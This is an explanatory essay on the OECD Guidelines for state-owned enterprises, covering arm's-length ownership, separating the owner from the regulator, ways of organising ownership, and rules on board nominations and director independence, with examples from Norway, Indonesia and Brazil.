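# The OECD Guidelines on State-Owned Enterprises: Arm's-Length Ownership and Politically Insulated Boards

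## What the Guidelines are and what problem they address

The OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises are recommendations to governments on how to own companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly high-income countries that compares policies and agrees common standards, adopted them in 2005 and revised them in 2015 and 2024. They are the main international standard on the subject. Their central recommendation is arm's-length ownership, in which the state acts through the formal powers of a shareholder, chiefly by choosing directors and setting objectives, and leaves management to the board.

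The OECD wrote the Guidelines mainly with utilities, transport, telecommunications, oil and finance in mind. A newer question is whether their model would also suit a state that owned or controlled an organisation building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The answer depends largely on which problem the model solves.

### The public, the managers and everyone in between

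A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a business that a government owns or controls, such as Amtrak, the American passenger railway, or RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The text now in force, the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024), defines SOEs broadly as any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and in which the state exercises ownership or control. This includes ordinary joint stock companies. It also includes corporations created by special statute if a large part of their activity is economic, meaning that a private operator could in principle do the same thing for profit. Central banks and regulatory agencies are generally excluded, even when they have a corporate form. A state can also control a company without owning most of it, for instance through a golden share, a share or legal right that gives the state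 special powers such as a veto regardless of its stake.

According to the OECD, governments own companies to deliver public services, to run natural monopolies that are hard to regulate, and to pursue strategic aims such as keeping an industry under national ownership or supporting a failing company that others depend on. The OECD takes no position on which activities belong in public ownership, but the introduction to the Guidelines describes market-led development as the most effective way to allocate resources, which suggests a preference for markets.

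In law and in rhetoric, the public owns these companies. No citizen can vote the shares, however, and a long line of people stands between the citizen and the person running the trains:

- Citizens elect a legislature, which holds the government to account.
- The government divides its work among ministries.
- A ministry, agency or state holding company serves as the ownership entity. It carries out the ownership function, which means appointing directors, setting and monitoring objectives, and voting the state's shares.
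- The board of directors guides strategy and supervises management. (Some countries split this body in two; "board" in the Guidelines then means the supervisory board.)
- Management, under a chief executive, runs the company.

The OECD describes this as a "complex chain of agents" whose principals are remote or hard to identify. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, but may have other aims. A minister may want jobs in a marginal district, a ministry of industry may want cheap electricity for the manufacturers it looks after, and managers may want to be left alone. The public's interest can get lost at each link, and with so many links it is hard to tell afterwards where that happened.

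When the OECD first described the chain of agents in 2005, the chain ended at the government. The 2015 edition, OECD (2015), added the legislature, which implies that members of parliament are also agents with interests of their own and cannot simply stand in for the public.

### Interference, neglect and the missing threats

The chain can fail in two opposite ways. Under political interference, ministers or officials bypass the board and intervene in the company's operations for political reasons. This blurs responsibility, because managers and ministers can blame each other, and makes the company less efficient. Under passive ownership, the state appoints a board and then stops paying attention. Managers and staff then have less incentive to act in the interests of the company or the public, and insiders are more likely to exploit the company for their own gain.

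According to the OECD, governments tend to neglect a state-owned enterprise (SOE) or meddle in it when they have several contradictory or unclear reasons for owning it. In 2005 the OECD wrote that SOEs may suffer "just as much" from interference as from distant ownership. Many of the individual rules restrain politicians, but a government that avoided interference by ignoring its companies would still fall short of the Guidelines, which call for an "informed and active owner".

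Shareholders of private companies also struggle to watch their managers, but two outside threats help them. If managers run a listed company badly, its share price tends to fall, and a buyer can acquire it cheaply and replace them. If the company cannot pay its debts, creditors can force it into bankruptcy, and the managers are likely to lose their posts. SOE managers often have less to fear from either threat. Nobody can buy a controlling stake that the state refuses to sell. As for bankruptcy, the OECD observed in 2005 that creditors and boards often assume an implicit state guarantee of an SOE's debts, which had in many instances led to excessive borrowing. Some SOEs also had legal forms that sheltered them from insolvency law, sometimes to keep a public service from suddenly stopping.

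SOEs are protected from takeover and bankruptcy only to a degree. The 2005 text describes SOEs as "often" protected from these two threats, while the wording since 2015 is that their managers "may" be. The OECD also recommends restoring part of the bankruptcy threat through legal forms that let an SOE start insolvency procedures and let creditors press their claims. The takeover threat can't be restored in a similar way while the state intends to keep control, so most of the missing discipline has to come from the owner and the board.

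The OECD reported in 2005 that the boards of state-owned enterprises in a number of countries tended to be too large, lacked business perspective and independent judgement, and sometimes included too many officials. In some countries, senior managers bypassed the board and reported directly to the government or the ownership entity. Such a board can't restrain a minister or supervise a chief executive, which is why the Guidelines put so much weight on who sits on the board and what it has the power to decide.

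### Legal standing

The Guidelines are the appendix to a Recommendation of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body. The text appears in the OECD's legal compendium as the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025). According to the compendium, Recommendations, unlike Decisions, do not legally bind members, so a government that ignores the Guidelines breaches no treaty. A Recommendation is still a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

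Adherents, which include OECD members and some non-members, commit only to "take due account" of the Guidelines and to promote their use. A non-member that wants to adhere is first reviewed by the OECD's Working Party on State Ownership and Privatisation Practices, the committee of government officials that drafts and maintains the text. The Working Party also reviews individual countries and reports to the Council on implementation, and the peer pressure this creates is the only means of enforcement. It last reported to the Council in 2021, and the next report is due in 2029.

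The Guidelines are written for governments and the officials who handle state ownership, although boards and managers may find them useful. The OECD calls them "outcomes-based", meaning that they describe the result and leave each government to choose the means. One country may centralise ownership in an agency, another in a holding company, and both can comply. This flexibility probably helps to explain why states with very different legal traditions could agree on one text. It also makes compliance harder to judge, since a government can nearly always argue that its own arrangement achieves the same outcome.

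The 2024 edition has seven chapters:

- I. Rationales for state ownership: why the state owns each company, and the duty to publish and review the reasons.
- II. The state's role as an owner: what the ownership entity does and what it leaves alone.
- III. State-owned enterprises in the marketplace: fair competition with private companies, and the separation of ownership from regulation.
- IV. Equitable treatment of shareholders and other investors: the rights of private co-owners.
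- V. Disclosure, transparency and accountability: reporting, risk management and audit.
- VI. The composition and responsibilities of boards: who sits on them and what they decide.
- VII. State-owned enterprises and sustainability: environmental and social goals, responsible business conduct and integrity.

Each chapter opens with one general guideline, followed by lettered ones, so that "VI.E" means the fifth guideline on boards. Annotations in the second half of the document explain the reasoning and suggest methods. Some of the most specific advice appears only there, including the list of office-holders who should stay off boards.

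### From 2005 to 2024

Work on the text began in 2002, when the OECD's steering group on corporate governance asked a working group on privatisation and state-owned assets to write non-binding guidelines. The drafters consulted SOE managers, state auditors, unions and parliamentarians, among others. The 2005 Guidelines had six chapters and already contained most of the model: a published ownership policy (the government's statement of why the state owns companies and how it will act as owner), no ministerial involvement in day-to-day management, and boards with the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive.

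The OECD issued further guidance between editions. In *Twenty Years of OECD Guidelines for State-Owned Enterprises*, GUBERNA, the Belgian institute of directors, cites a 2010 guide on accountability and a 2013 study of SOE boards in more than 30 economies. It says that efforts to make boards professional and shield them from ad hoc political intervention had generally worked by then but still fell short of the OECD's standard.

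The 2015 revision strengthened several recommendations. In 2005 the OECD had suggested that centralising the ownership function "may" help clarify who exercises the state's rights. In 2015 it recommended that the state centralise the function in a single entity, or use a co-ordinating body where that is impossible. A new opening chapter called on governments to define their reasons for owning each company. Board nominations now had to be merit-based as well as transparent. The revision also added separate guidelines on limiting political interference in board processes and on independent directors, broadly people with no material tie to the company, its management, its major shareholders or the state.

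The OECD then issued a companion text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Anti-Corruption and Integrity* (2019). It called for boards able to act autonomously "from the state as a whole" and for separating ownership from other government functions to reduce opportunities for political intervention. When the Working Party published its draft revisions for comment (OECD, 2023), it listed the 2019 text among the things the new edition should reflect and proposed new eligibility criteria for directors that would cover political affiliation.

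The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the revised Guidelines on 3 May 2024. The most visible change in the published edition, OECD (2024), is a new chapter on sustainability; the structure is otherwise the same. The changes that matter for arm's-length ownership are in the existing chapters. The state should now set out its expectations as owner, meaning the written aims and targets that the ownership entity gives the board, and redefine them only when the company's mission has fundamentally changed. Communication between the state and the board should typically go through the chair. It is now considered good practice for the chair to be independent, whereas the 2015 guideline recommended only that the chair and the chief executive be different people.

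The rule on politicians as board members best shows how the Guidelines have changed. In 2005, an annotation allowed people from "the political constituencies" to join a board if they were as competent as other directors and did not act as a conduit for undue political influence. In 2015, an annotation advised against appointing heads of state, heads of government and ministers. It added that "a case can be made for a certain political oversight" where a company carried out important public service obligations (duties to provide a service that the market would not provide, or not sufficiently, on commercial terms).

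By 2024 the rule had moved into guideline VI.E itself. Politicians who can "materially influence the operating conditions" of SOEs should not serve on their boards, and those who have left such a position should wait out a fixed cooling-off period before joining one. The annotation adds secretaries of state, heads of regulatory agencies, and deputies to the list of excluded people, and drops the 2015 allowance for political oversight.

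So the test has shifted from how a politician behaves on the board to which office he or she holds, which an outsider can check far more easily. A politician with no material influence over the company's conditions may still serve, and so may civil servants, if the state nominates them on merit and applies conflict-of-interest rules to them.

### Who decides what

Put together, the 2024 text divides the work roughly as follows.

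| Who | Decides | Stays out of |
|---|---|---|
| Government, answering to the legislature | Why the state owns the company; the ownership policy; public policy objectives | Running the company |
| Ownership entity | The state's votes and board nominations; the company's broad mandate, financial targets and risk tolerance | Operational decisions, such as whom the company hires |
| Board | Strategy; hiring, pay and dismissal of the chief executive; oversight of risk | Day-to-day management |
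| Management | Daily operations; how to carry out the strategy | Supervising itself |
| Separate regulator | Market rules, for the SOE and its competitors alike | Acting as owner |

The government that owns an imaginary railway decides that remote towns should keep their trains, so it makes this a public service obligation and openly pays the net cost. The ownership entity includes the obligation and a target rate of return in its expectations for the railway. The board approves a plan that meets both and can replace a chief executive who fails to deliver it. Management draws up the timetable. A regulator outside the ownership entity sets the terms on which rival operators use the track. A minister who wants an extra stop in her constituency cannot properly order the railway's managers to add one.

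In practice, an objective and a strategy can be hard to tell apart. The OECD conceded in 2005 that the difference "can be rather unclear" and that owners may be tempted to cross the line between them. The 2024 text still has this kind of overlap on risk. Guideline II.F.3 has the ownership entity set expectations on risk tolerance, while the annotation to VI.J has the board oversee which kinds of risk the company will accept and how much of each. In a railway, the ownership entity and the board can probably settle this between them. The overlap matters more in a company that is important to the public mainly because of the risks it takes.

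## Separating the state as owner from the state as regulator and customer

In the railway example, the regulator works outside the ownership entity because of Guideline III.A. This guideline recommends "a clear separation" between ownership and any other state function that may influence the company's market, particularly regulation and policy-making. The annotation extends the separation to state bodies that are customers or main suppliers of the company.

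### Which roles have to be apart

A market regulator sets prices, grants licences and decides the terms on which companies may use a shared network. If the ministry that does this also owns one of the companies, the state becomes, in the OECD's words, "a major market player and an arbitrator". The ministry can protect its dividend by refusing rivals licences or overcharging them for access. Private companies may decide not to invest even if they only suspect such favouritism, which is presumably why the OECD wants governments to address perceived conflicts of interest as well as real ones.

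A separate regulator may still go easy on public bodies. According to the introduction to the Guidelines, enforcing rules against a company the government controls can cause friction inside the government. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) describes a study in which Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private compliance at more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act, and at more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones.

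A London School of Economics blog post on the same study reports that public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were 20% less likely than private violators to be fined, but only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Many of these facilities belong to cities or counties, while state and federal agencies enforce the two laws, so the gap in fines existed even though owner and regulator were often already separate. One possible reason is that the residents whom the law protects end up paying the fine on their city's power plant.

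The state's roles as owner and policy-maker conflict over what an SOE is for, because governments use SOEs to carry out policies such as regional development or economic stabilisation. A ministry that both makes the policy and owns the company can do this without writing down the aim or its cost. When the company then loses money, nobody can tell whether the policy or the management was at fault. If another part of the state owns the company, the ministry has to spell out what it wants.

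A further conflict arises when the state buys from a company it owns. A health ministry that owns a vaccine maker and buys its vaccines wants a low price as a customer but a high one as an owner. If it overpays, it gives its company a hidden subsidy and shuts out competitors that could have supplied the vaccine for less. If it underpays, the company looks badly run when it isn't. A government that regulates AI companies while buying from them, as the US government does, has a related conflict even if it owns no shares in them.

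### A grid company before and after the split

The state's roles as owner and regulator can conflict. *Safeguarding State-Owned Enterprises from Undue Influence*, a 2023 OECD report on how governments apply the companion anti-corruption guidelines, gives the example of ministries that answer for a company's financial results and also set its tariffs.

Suppose an energy ministry owns a grid company, collects its dividend and sets the tariff for carrying electricity. The grid carries 20 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. It costs €600 million a year to run, including wear on the equipment, and the state has €4 billion invested in it. A private investor in a similar grid would expect a return of about 5%, or €200 million a year. Leaving out tax and debt, a tariff of 4 cents per kWh brings in €800 million, which covers the running costs and that return.

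The ministry has reasons to choose a different tariff. In a year when its budget is short, it charges 4.5 cents. Users pay an extra €100 million and the dividend rises to €300 million. The increase is in effect a tax that no legislature voted for. In an election year the ministry charges 3.2 cents instead. Profit falls to €40 million and the managers start to put off replacing old lines. The ministry doesn't have much reason in either year to ask whether the grid should cost €600 million to run, because it can cover any waste through the tariff.

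If the state splits these roles, an independent regulator sets the tariff, an ownership entity in the finance ministry holds the shares, and the energy ministry keeps energy policy. The regulator compares the company with grids abroad and concludes that an efficient one would cost €550 million to run. It allows that amount plus the 5% return, for a total of €750 million, or 3.75 cents per kWh.

| Who sets the tariff | Tariff (cents per kWh) | Revenue (€m) | Costs (€m) | Profit (€m) | Return |
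|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry short of money | 4.5 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 7.5% |
| Ministry before an election | 3.2 | 640 | 600 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Regulator, company's costs unchanged | 3.75 | 750 | 600 | 150 | 3.8% |
| Regulator, company cuts costs | 3.75 | 750 | 550 | 200 | 5.0% |

The ownership entity can no longer raise the tariff, so it can only get its €200 million if the board cuts costs. If the energy ministry wants the company to connect remote wind farms at a loss of €20 million a year, it now has to define this as a public service obligation and find the money.

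The finance ministry is the weak point of the new arrangement because it also gains from a high tariff, and its minister sits in the same cabinet as the energy minister. The split protects users only if the regulator can say no to both ministers.

### One owner with enough staff

Guideline III.A specifies which functions must be separate. Under Guideline II.D, a single entity should exercise ownership, and the annotation recommends that this entity be either independent or under one minister.

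The guidelines on centralising ownership and on separating it from regulation support each other. According to the OECD, full centralisation will probably separate the functions automatically, because a government that undertakes such a reform is unlikely to give the shares to a body with strong regulatory powers. The most likely exception is a finance ministry that owns banks and also helps to regulate financial markets. The OECD has anecdotal evidence that most states with a central owner chose one to achieve this separation. Finland put ownership in the Prime Minister's Office mainly to create a unit independent of regulation.

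A government can also satisfy III.A without centralising ownership. An energy ministry can keep its shares in the grid company if a truly autonomous regulator sets the tariff, although the ministry would still combine ownership with policy-making. The OECD still expects centralisation to make ownership policy more consistent and to let the state build pools of experts, for example in financial reporting or board nomination, that no single ministry could justify employing.

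Where a single owner is impossible, II.D recommends a co-ordinating body with a mandate across the whole government. This specialised unit advises the ministries holding the shares and tries to prevent them from giving companies contradictory mandates. Ideally it also writes the ownership policy, and it can take over board nominations or performance monitoring.

Either kind of body needs people who can challenge the companies. In the grid example, the company's managers know far better than the owner whether €600 million is too much. Guideline II.E therefore recommends that the ownership entity have the capacity and competencies to do its job. The annotations list legal, financial, economic, sectoral, sustainability and management skills. They also suggest giving the entity some freedom over budget and pay, and using fixed-term contracts, secondments from the private sector and outside advisers.

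Few governments use that freedom. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) found that 41 of 51 jurisdictions staffed their ownership entities only with public servants, and 39 funded them only from the government budget. But Sweden and Norway belong to both groups, and the report presents their ownership policies as examples for others. So these figures are a poor guide to quality. They cover only the sources of staff and money, not whether an owner has enough of either. Funding an ownership entity from dividends, as 12 jurisdictions do at least in part, also has the drawback of giving the entity its own reason to want high dividends, much like the energy ministry in the example.

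### Four ways to organise ownership

Governments organise ownership in four main ways. The counts in the table come from the 2024 report, which covers 55 jurisdictions.

| Arrangement | Who appoints directors | Who sets objectives | How it tends to fail | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agency or ministry | The central owner, often together with the sector ministry | The central owner | Politicians capture it, or it has too few staff for so many industries | 17 | Finland |
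| Co-ordinating body | Sector ministries, with the body advising on or screening candidates | Sector ministries, with advice from the body | Ministries ignore the advice | 12 | United Kingdom |
| Dispersed line ministries | Each ministry, for its own companies | Each ministry | The owner and the policy-maker answer to the same minister | 15 | Slovak Republic |
| State holding company | The holding company, whose own board the state appoints | The state for the holding company, which then sets them for its subsidiaries | Politicians capture the holding company, or the extra layer hides who decided what | No separate count; examples in 14 jurisdictions | Singapore |

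Only 6 of the 17 central owners, including Sweden's and Italy's, are solely responsible for ownership. The other 11 oversee a large part of the state's companies and leave the rest to ministries. The 11 jurisdictions missing from the table use hybrids. In seven of them, such as Switzerland and Brazil, two ministries share ownership of each company. Usually the finance ministry sets financial targets and a sector ministry sets policy priorities. In the other four, such as Belgium, separate institutions each own a portfolio outright.

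Holding companies are not counted separately because they appear under several of these headings. Finland's central owner has one, Solidium. Kazakhstan has several large ones, the most important being Samruk-Kazyna, according to the OECD's review of the country. The 2024 report still classes Kazakhstan as dispersed. Putting shares into a holding company centralises ownership only if there is one holding company, or one body above them all.

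The British arrangement shows how a co-ordinating body can have influence without the final say. UK Government Investments (UKGI), a company owned by the Treasury, represents government departments as shareholders and advises them. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2021) describes the usual process for appointing directors to the boards of companies in UKGI's portfolio. UKGI helps to set the selection criteria, the company runs the search with outside headhunters, and a UKGI employee joins the interview panel. A minister or the shareholding department must then approve the company's preferred candidate, and can refuse even against UKGI's advice.

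Other co-ordinating bodies vary in how much power they have. Lithuania's advises on companies' targets and suggests board candidates, while Latvia's organises supervisory board nominations but leaves shareholder rights with the sector ministries. The OECD warns that if the body's role is limited enough, this model is hard to distinguish from dispersed ownership.

In the Slovak Republic, line ministries own the companies, and the department for shareholders' rights in each ministry reports directly to the minister. According to the OECD's 2023 report, this reporting line partly guarantees the owner's autonomy. It may well protect the department from other officials in the ministry, but it can't do so from the minister, who also controls policy for the same industry. Germany, Japan, Ukraine and the United States also have dispersed ownership, so the model is not confined to countries with weak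 institutions.

Singapore's Temasek is the favorite example of advocates of state holding companies. The Jakarta Post's *The shareholder state is making a comeback* (2026), an opinion piece, credits Temasek's success to the institutional separation between political leaders and investment managers. A holding company under ordinary company law can also buy, sell and restructure its businesses more easily than a ministry can.

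The share of jurisdictions with a centralised or co-ordinated ownership model fell from 60% in 2021 to 53% in the OECD's 2024 report. The share with centralised ownership alone fell from about 41% to 31%. The OECD's account of the trend is misleading because the 2024 report compared the 53% with the 2021 figure for centralised ownership alone, and so showed a rise from 41%. OECD (2025), a report to the OECD Council on the anti-corruption guidelines, repeated this as progress.

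Some of this fall comes from changes in the sample, since Russia and Spain dropped out and the United States and Luxembourg came in. Some countries also changed category, with Hungary going from centralised to dispersed ownership and Ireland and Poland from co-ordinated to dispersed. The share of countries with dispersed ownership rose from 17% to 27%, which the OECD attributes partly to new jurisdictions and partly to some "stepping back from good practice". It is unclear how much practice changed, but the figures don't support the claim that centralisation is advancing.

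### One target for capture

A central owner can fill the boards of the power company, the railway and the state banks, so a president, party or business group that gains control of it controls all of those boards at once. If ownership were spread across ministries, they would have to win over each ministry separately.

The annotation to II.D of the Guidelines warns that pooling corporate powers in one entity may bring risks where the rule of law is weak, governance is poor or perceived corruption is high, and that governments should weigh these risks when choosing an ownership model. It adds that holding companies may be unsuitable where their own governance is vulnerable to political interference.

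Indonesia is a current test of this separation. In 2025 its government began to consolidate its SOEs, more than 1,000 of them by The Jakarta Post's count, under a new fund called Danantara. President Prabowo Subianto appointed his investment minister as chief executive and the deputy minister for SOEs as chief operating officer, according to a press report republished by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (APSN, 2025). The investment minister was therefore responsible for both investment policy and running the owner, the combination that III.A warns against. The board also included current and former executives of the World Bank and a state bank, and analysts saw these appointments as an effort to calm fears of interference.

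Those fears persisted a year later. In another republished report, APSN (2026), the analyst Ronny P. Sasmita warned that without discipline and independence from politics, Danantara could become a "massive superholding" weighed down by old problems. His warning concerns the fund's design and is not evidence of misuse. Still, Danantara and Temasek are both state holding companies, so their legal form can't explain Temasek's reputation for independence.

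The weight of this objection depends on who is trying to capture the companies. A president who can dismiss any minister can already influence every company, and a central owner mostly makes that influence more direct. An industry lobby usually has influence over one ministry, so moving the company to a central owner weakens the lobby. Centralisation looks most dangerous when rival parties hold different ministries and monitor each other, because it could give one party control of all the companies.

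The formal structure may also matter less than either side assumes. The OECD observes in its 2023 report that in corruption cases politicians often bypass the ownership entity and its procedures.

To shield the ownership entity, the Guidelines recommend clear legal rules, transparent relations with other public bodies and accountability to the legislature. For holding companies, they also recommend "rigorous objectives" and high standards of integrity. The companion anti-corruption guidelines add requirements for the entity's own staff. In the 2025 report to the Council, 89% of the responding governments had formal hiring rules for their ownership entities, but only 63% included integrity and eligibility requirements. Only 52% both had a framework for communication with SOEs and recorded that communication. All 27 respondents were OECD members, so the figures provide little information about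 the countries where the risk is greatest.

For those countries the remedy is probably not enough. Rules on hiring and record-keeping restrain an ownership entity only if courts, auditors and legislators can enforce them, and a country with a weak rule of law is short of such enforcers. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, makes a similar point about reforms in Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam, warning that centralising ownership without proper oversight risks masking political capture. The annotation advises a government in this position to consider the risk but doesn't recommend another model.

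The second-best option in II.D, a co-ordinating body, might suit such a government better than the first. In Bulgaria, ministries hold the shares, while a co-ordinating agency appoints the committee that nominates independent directors of large SOEs and reviews all board appointments. Anyone who wants to pack a board has to get past both institutions. The OECD recommends co-ordinating bodies for other reasons, and a leader who controls both institutions would defeat the arrangement. But this arrangement avoids putting all the state's corporate power in one place, and it relies less on the courts.

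### Whether separation breaks co-ordination

Critics can also object that separation divides decisions that need to be made together. A government that wants to build wind farms needs the grid, the tariff and the subsidies to change at the same time. With three bodies in charge, each can wait for the others to act. The annotation to III.A states, without offering evidence, that separation "need not prevent necessary co-ordination" and that it makes the state's objectives more transparent.

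Norway divides the work in its oil sector between a national oil company that drills, a ministry that sets policy and a regulator that provides oversight and technical expertise. Development institutions have considered recommending this "Norwegian Model" to other producers. Thurber, Hults and Heller's *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (2011) compared ten oil-producing countries and concluded that separating these functions was not a prerequisite for successful oil development. Separation had worked where institutions were capable and political competition was strong. Leaders without serious rivals often seemed to manage well enough with one body doing everything, although this might not survive a change in politics. The study found that countries without capable institutions may do better to keep the functions together until those institutions develop.

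The hardest cases were countries with lively political competition and weak institutions. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version of the study, gives Nigeria as an example. No single body can control the sector there, and separation is often impossible to carry out. The advice for such countries is to build technical and institutional capacity in small, lasting steps.

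Ten cases can't establish cause and effect, and a country that separates functions well probably does many other things well too. The study also measures the oil sector's performance, and the earlier version explicitly excludes effects on human welfare, whereas the OECD calls separation a "fundamental prerequisite" for fair competition between SOEs and private companies. A country could pump oil efficiently through one all-powerful state company and still treat competitors unfairly, so the study's finding and the OECD's claim may both be true.

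Even so, the oil study weakens the case for separating functions everywhere and at once. Each new body needs its own experts. In a country where only a handful of people understand the industry, a regulator and an ownership entity will compete for them, and the company can often pay more than either. The same shortage could arise in a rich country if the industry is new enough.

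## How directors are chosen, and how they can be removed

An owner that leaves management to the board influences the company mainly by choosing its directors. A minister who wants to run the company anyway can do so without giving orders if she fills the board with loyal people. The Guidelines therefore cover how the state should pick directors, whom it should not pick, and when it may dismiss them.

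### From evaluation to election

Guideline II.F.2 asks the ownership entity to take an active part in nominating every board and to protect the process from undue political influence. The OECD spreads the details over the annotations to two chapters. Put in order and applied to the imaginary railway, the steps are roughly these:

1. The board evaluates itself under the direction of its chair, with an external review at least every three years. The railway's board finds that none of its members has ever managed a large software project, although the company is about to replace its signalling.
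2. The ownership entity draws up a profile of the skills the board needs, based on the evaluation and the company's long-term strategy. The board can make recommendations about the profile.
3. The ownership entity searches for candidates, for example through recruitment agencies or international advertisements.
4. It can also keep a database of qualified people, which it fills through an open competition.
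5. A nomination committee or a specialised commission compares the candidates with the profile. Background checks belong here, as do declarations of assets where appropriate.
6. The state discloses the proposed names before the shareholders' meeting, with information about each candidate's background, integrity and expertise.
7. The shareholders vote. If the company has no shareholders' meeting, the ownership entity appoints the directors itself and should follow the same steps.

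The OECD recommends that nominations follow a profile and that the state disclose candidates in advance. It only calls the committee and the database useful, so a government could claim to follow II.F.2 without either.

The OECD advises against using board evaluations to "deselect" individual directors, because a director who expects to be marked down for asking awkward questions may stop asking them. Evaluations should instead be used to identify the skills the next recruit must bring. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 44% of 41 jurisdictions had a formal process for using evaluations in nominations, and another 32% did so informally.

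A minister may still influence the choice of directors when a company has a nomination committee. In Norway, an official from the trade ministry has sat on the nomination committees of companies in its portfolio. According to a ministry document published by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, this official brings the views of the ministry, and possibly of the government, on both the skills a board needs and individual candidates. The committee publishes its recommendation before the shareholders' meeting. The state's influence is a known part of the procedure, which is better than private, informal influence, but outsiders may struggle to tell which arguments came from the minister.

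Once elected, directors should not act as delegates of whoever nominated them. Guideline VI.C also gives all directors the same legal responsibilities, so a ministry official on the board should not be exempt from personal liability. That liability burdens the official, but it probably protects the board just as much, because it gives him a good reason to refuse an improper request from his minister.

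### Who should stay off the board

The office-based test in Guideline VI.E applies to each kind of candidate as follows. The annotation to II.C adds terms for civil servants.

| Person | May he or she serve? |
|---|---|
| Head of state or government, minister, secretary of state, head of a regulatory agency, or a deputy to any of them | No |
| Other politician who can materially influence the company's operating conditions | No |
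| Former politician who had such influence | Only after a cooling-off period fixed in advance |
| Former public official | After a cooling-off period, where appropriate |
| Politician without such influence | Not barred, but does not count as independent if he or she holds elected office |
| Civil servant, including staff of the ownership entity | Yes, if chosen on merit and subject to conflict-of-interest rules |

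Civil servants on the board must be as competent as the other directors and must not bring political influence to it beyond the state's role as owner. They should take no part in regulatory decisions about the same company. The OECD also warns against electing too many of them.

It is slightly odd that an official still working for the ministry may join a board at once, while one who has just resigned may have to wait. Under the annotation, the waiting period should be "appropriate and substantiated", so governments can presumably limit it to officials with a real conflict of interest.

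The Guidelines do not specify how long anyone should wait. The Corporate Governance Institute at Frankfurt School (2023), a German research centre, pointed this out when the OECD consulted on the draft, and proposed at least two years, with one year for exceptional cases. It warned that a very short period would defeat the purpose. The OECD adopted no minimum, so a government can comply with a wait of a few months. Latvia requires that the officials it puts on boards have had no involvement with a political party for the previous 24 months.

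In the OECD survey, 12 of 48 jurisdictions did not ban elected politicians from SOE boards. Some of the 12 may still comply with VI.E, for example a country that lets a village councillor sit on the board of the national airline. The OECD adds that appointing elected politicians may be uncommon even where it is legal.

### Brazil's ban and its suspension

Brazil has a stricter rule than the OECD's. Its 2016 law on state companies set minimum academic and professional requirements for directors. *Estatuto Jurídico das Estatais* (2019), a Brazilian law article, describes these requirements as a way to stop parties from sharing out the top posts among their protégés.

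The law also barred ministers, state and municipal secretaries, and senior political appointees without a permanent civil service post. Brasil de Fato reports that a separate ban covered anyone who had taken part in a party's decision-making or in an election campaign during the previous 36 months. Both bans applied to boards and executive posts. The campaign ban goes well beyond VI.E because it covers even a campaign organiser who has never held office.

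Guandalini Junior's *Limits of Political Designation to State-Owned Companies' Management* analyses political interference in these companies as an agency conflict, much as the OECD does, and examines whether the campaign ban must be read more narrowly to fit the constitution. The Communist Party of Brazil challenged the constitutionality of the bans in the Supreme Court, arguing that they violated equality, equal access to public posts and the freedom to take part in politics.

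On 16 March 2023, Justice Ricardo Lewandowski suspended parts of both bans on his own authority, pending a decision by the full court. His order, quoted in a study published by Brazil's senate, cited the exceptional urgency of the request. The rest of the law, including the minimum requirements for directors, stayed in force. Ministers, secretaries and political appointees became eligible. Lewandowski also limited the campaign ban to people still active in party leadership or campaign work, so appointees no longer had to wait 36 months and only had to give up their party ties when they took the job.

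A new government under President Lula had taken office that January, so demand for board seats was high. The lower house of Congress had also voted to loosen the law, although one chamber's vote could not change it alone. Congresso em Foco's *Mudança na Lei das Estatais volta à pauta do STF* linked the vote to Lula's choice of Aloizio Mercadante, a political ally, to head the national development bank.

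The full court upheld both bans on 9 May 2024, six days after the OECD adopted its revised Guidelines. Four justices dissented to varying degrees, and one would have kept the campaign ban but cut the wait to 21 months. The majority held that state companies are especially vulnerable to misuse of funds because they mix public and private features, and that the legislature could respond with such restrictions. The majority cited the OECD's anti-corruption guidelines in support.

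The court then decided unanimously that everyone appointed while the suspension was in force could stay, because it wanted to avoid abrupt changes at the top of the companies. The bans survived, but important parts of them had been out of force for nearly 14 months. The court's reason is close to the OECD's own reason for secure tenure. Rules that protect directors from sudden removal also protect badly chosen ones, which makes a gap in the entry rules more harmful.

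### What counts as independent

A board with no ministers can still lack independent directors, so Guideline VI.D recommends an "appropriate number" of them, enough to counterbalance any state representatives.

Under the 2024 definition, an independent director has no material interest in the company, such as income from it beyond the board fee. The director also has no relationship that creates a conflict of interest and could compromise objective judgement. This covers relationships with the company, its management, the state, other major shareholders, and institutions or interest groups with a direct interest in the company's operations. The state should choose independent directors on merit, and they should have an "independent mindset" and enough competence for the job.

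The OECD earlier drew up a benchmark from the 2015 Guidelines and best practice to compare national definitions. Those definitions differ from the benchmark more than one would expect.

| Subject | 2015 benchmark | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Past work for the company | None as executive, manager, employee or auditor within a set number of years | No relationship that creates a conflict; no set period |
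| Money | No significant shareholding; no business with the company in the past year | No material interest, including indirect pay |
| Ties to the state | Not listed | Excludes civil servants, public officials and elected officials |
| Interest groups | Not listed | Excludes ties to groups with a direct interest in the company |
| Family ties | Excluded | Good practice, but only in the annotation to VI.D |
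| Length of service | Term limits | Not in the definition; the annotation to VI.C suggests them as one option |
| Personal qualities | Not listed | Merit, independent mindset, competence |

The new definition's main addition is that it excludes people who work for the state. Under the benchmark alone, a ministry official with no past in the company could count as independent. But the new definition is harder to check, because records can show whether a candidate audited the company three years ago but not whether they have an independent mindset.

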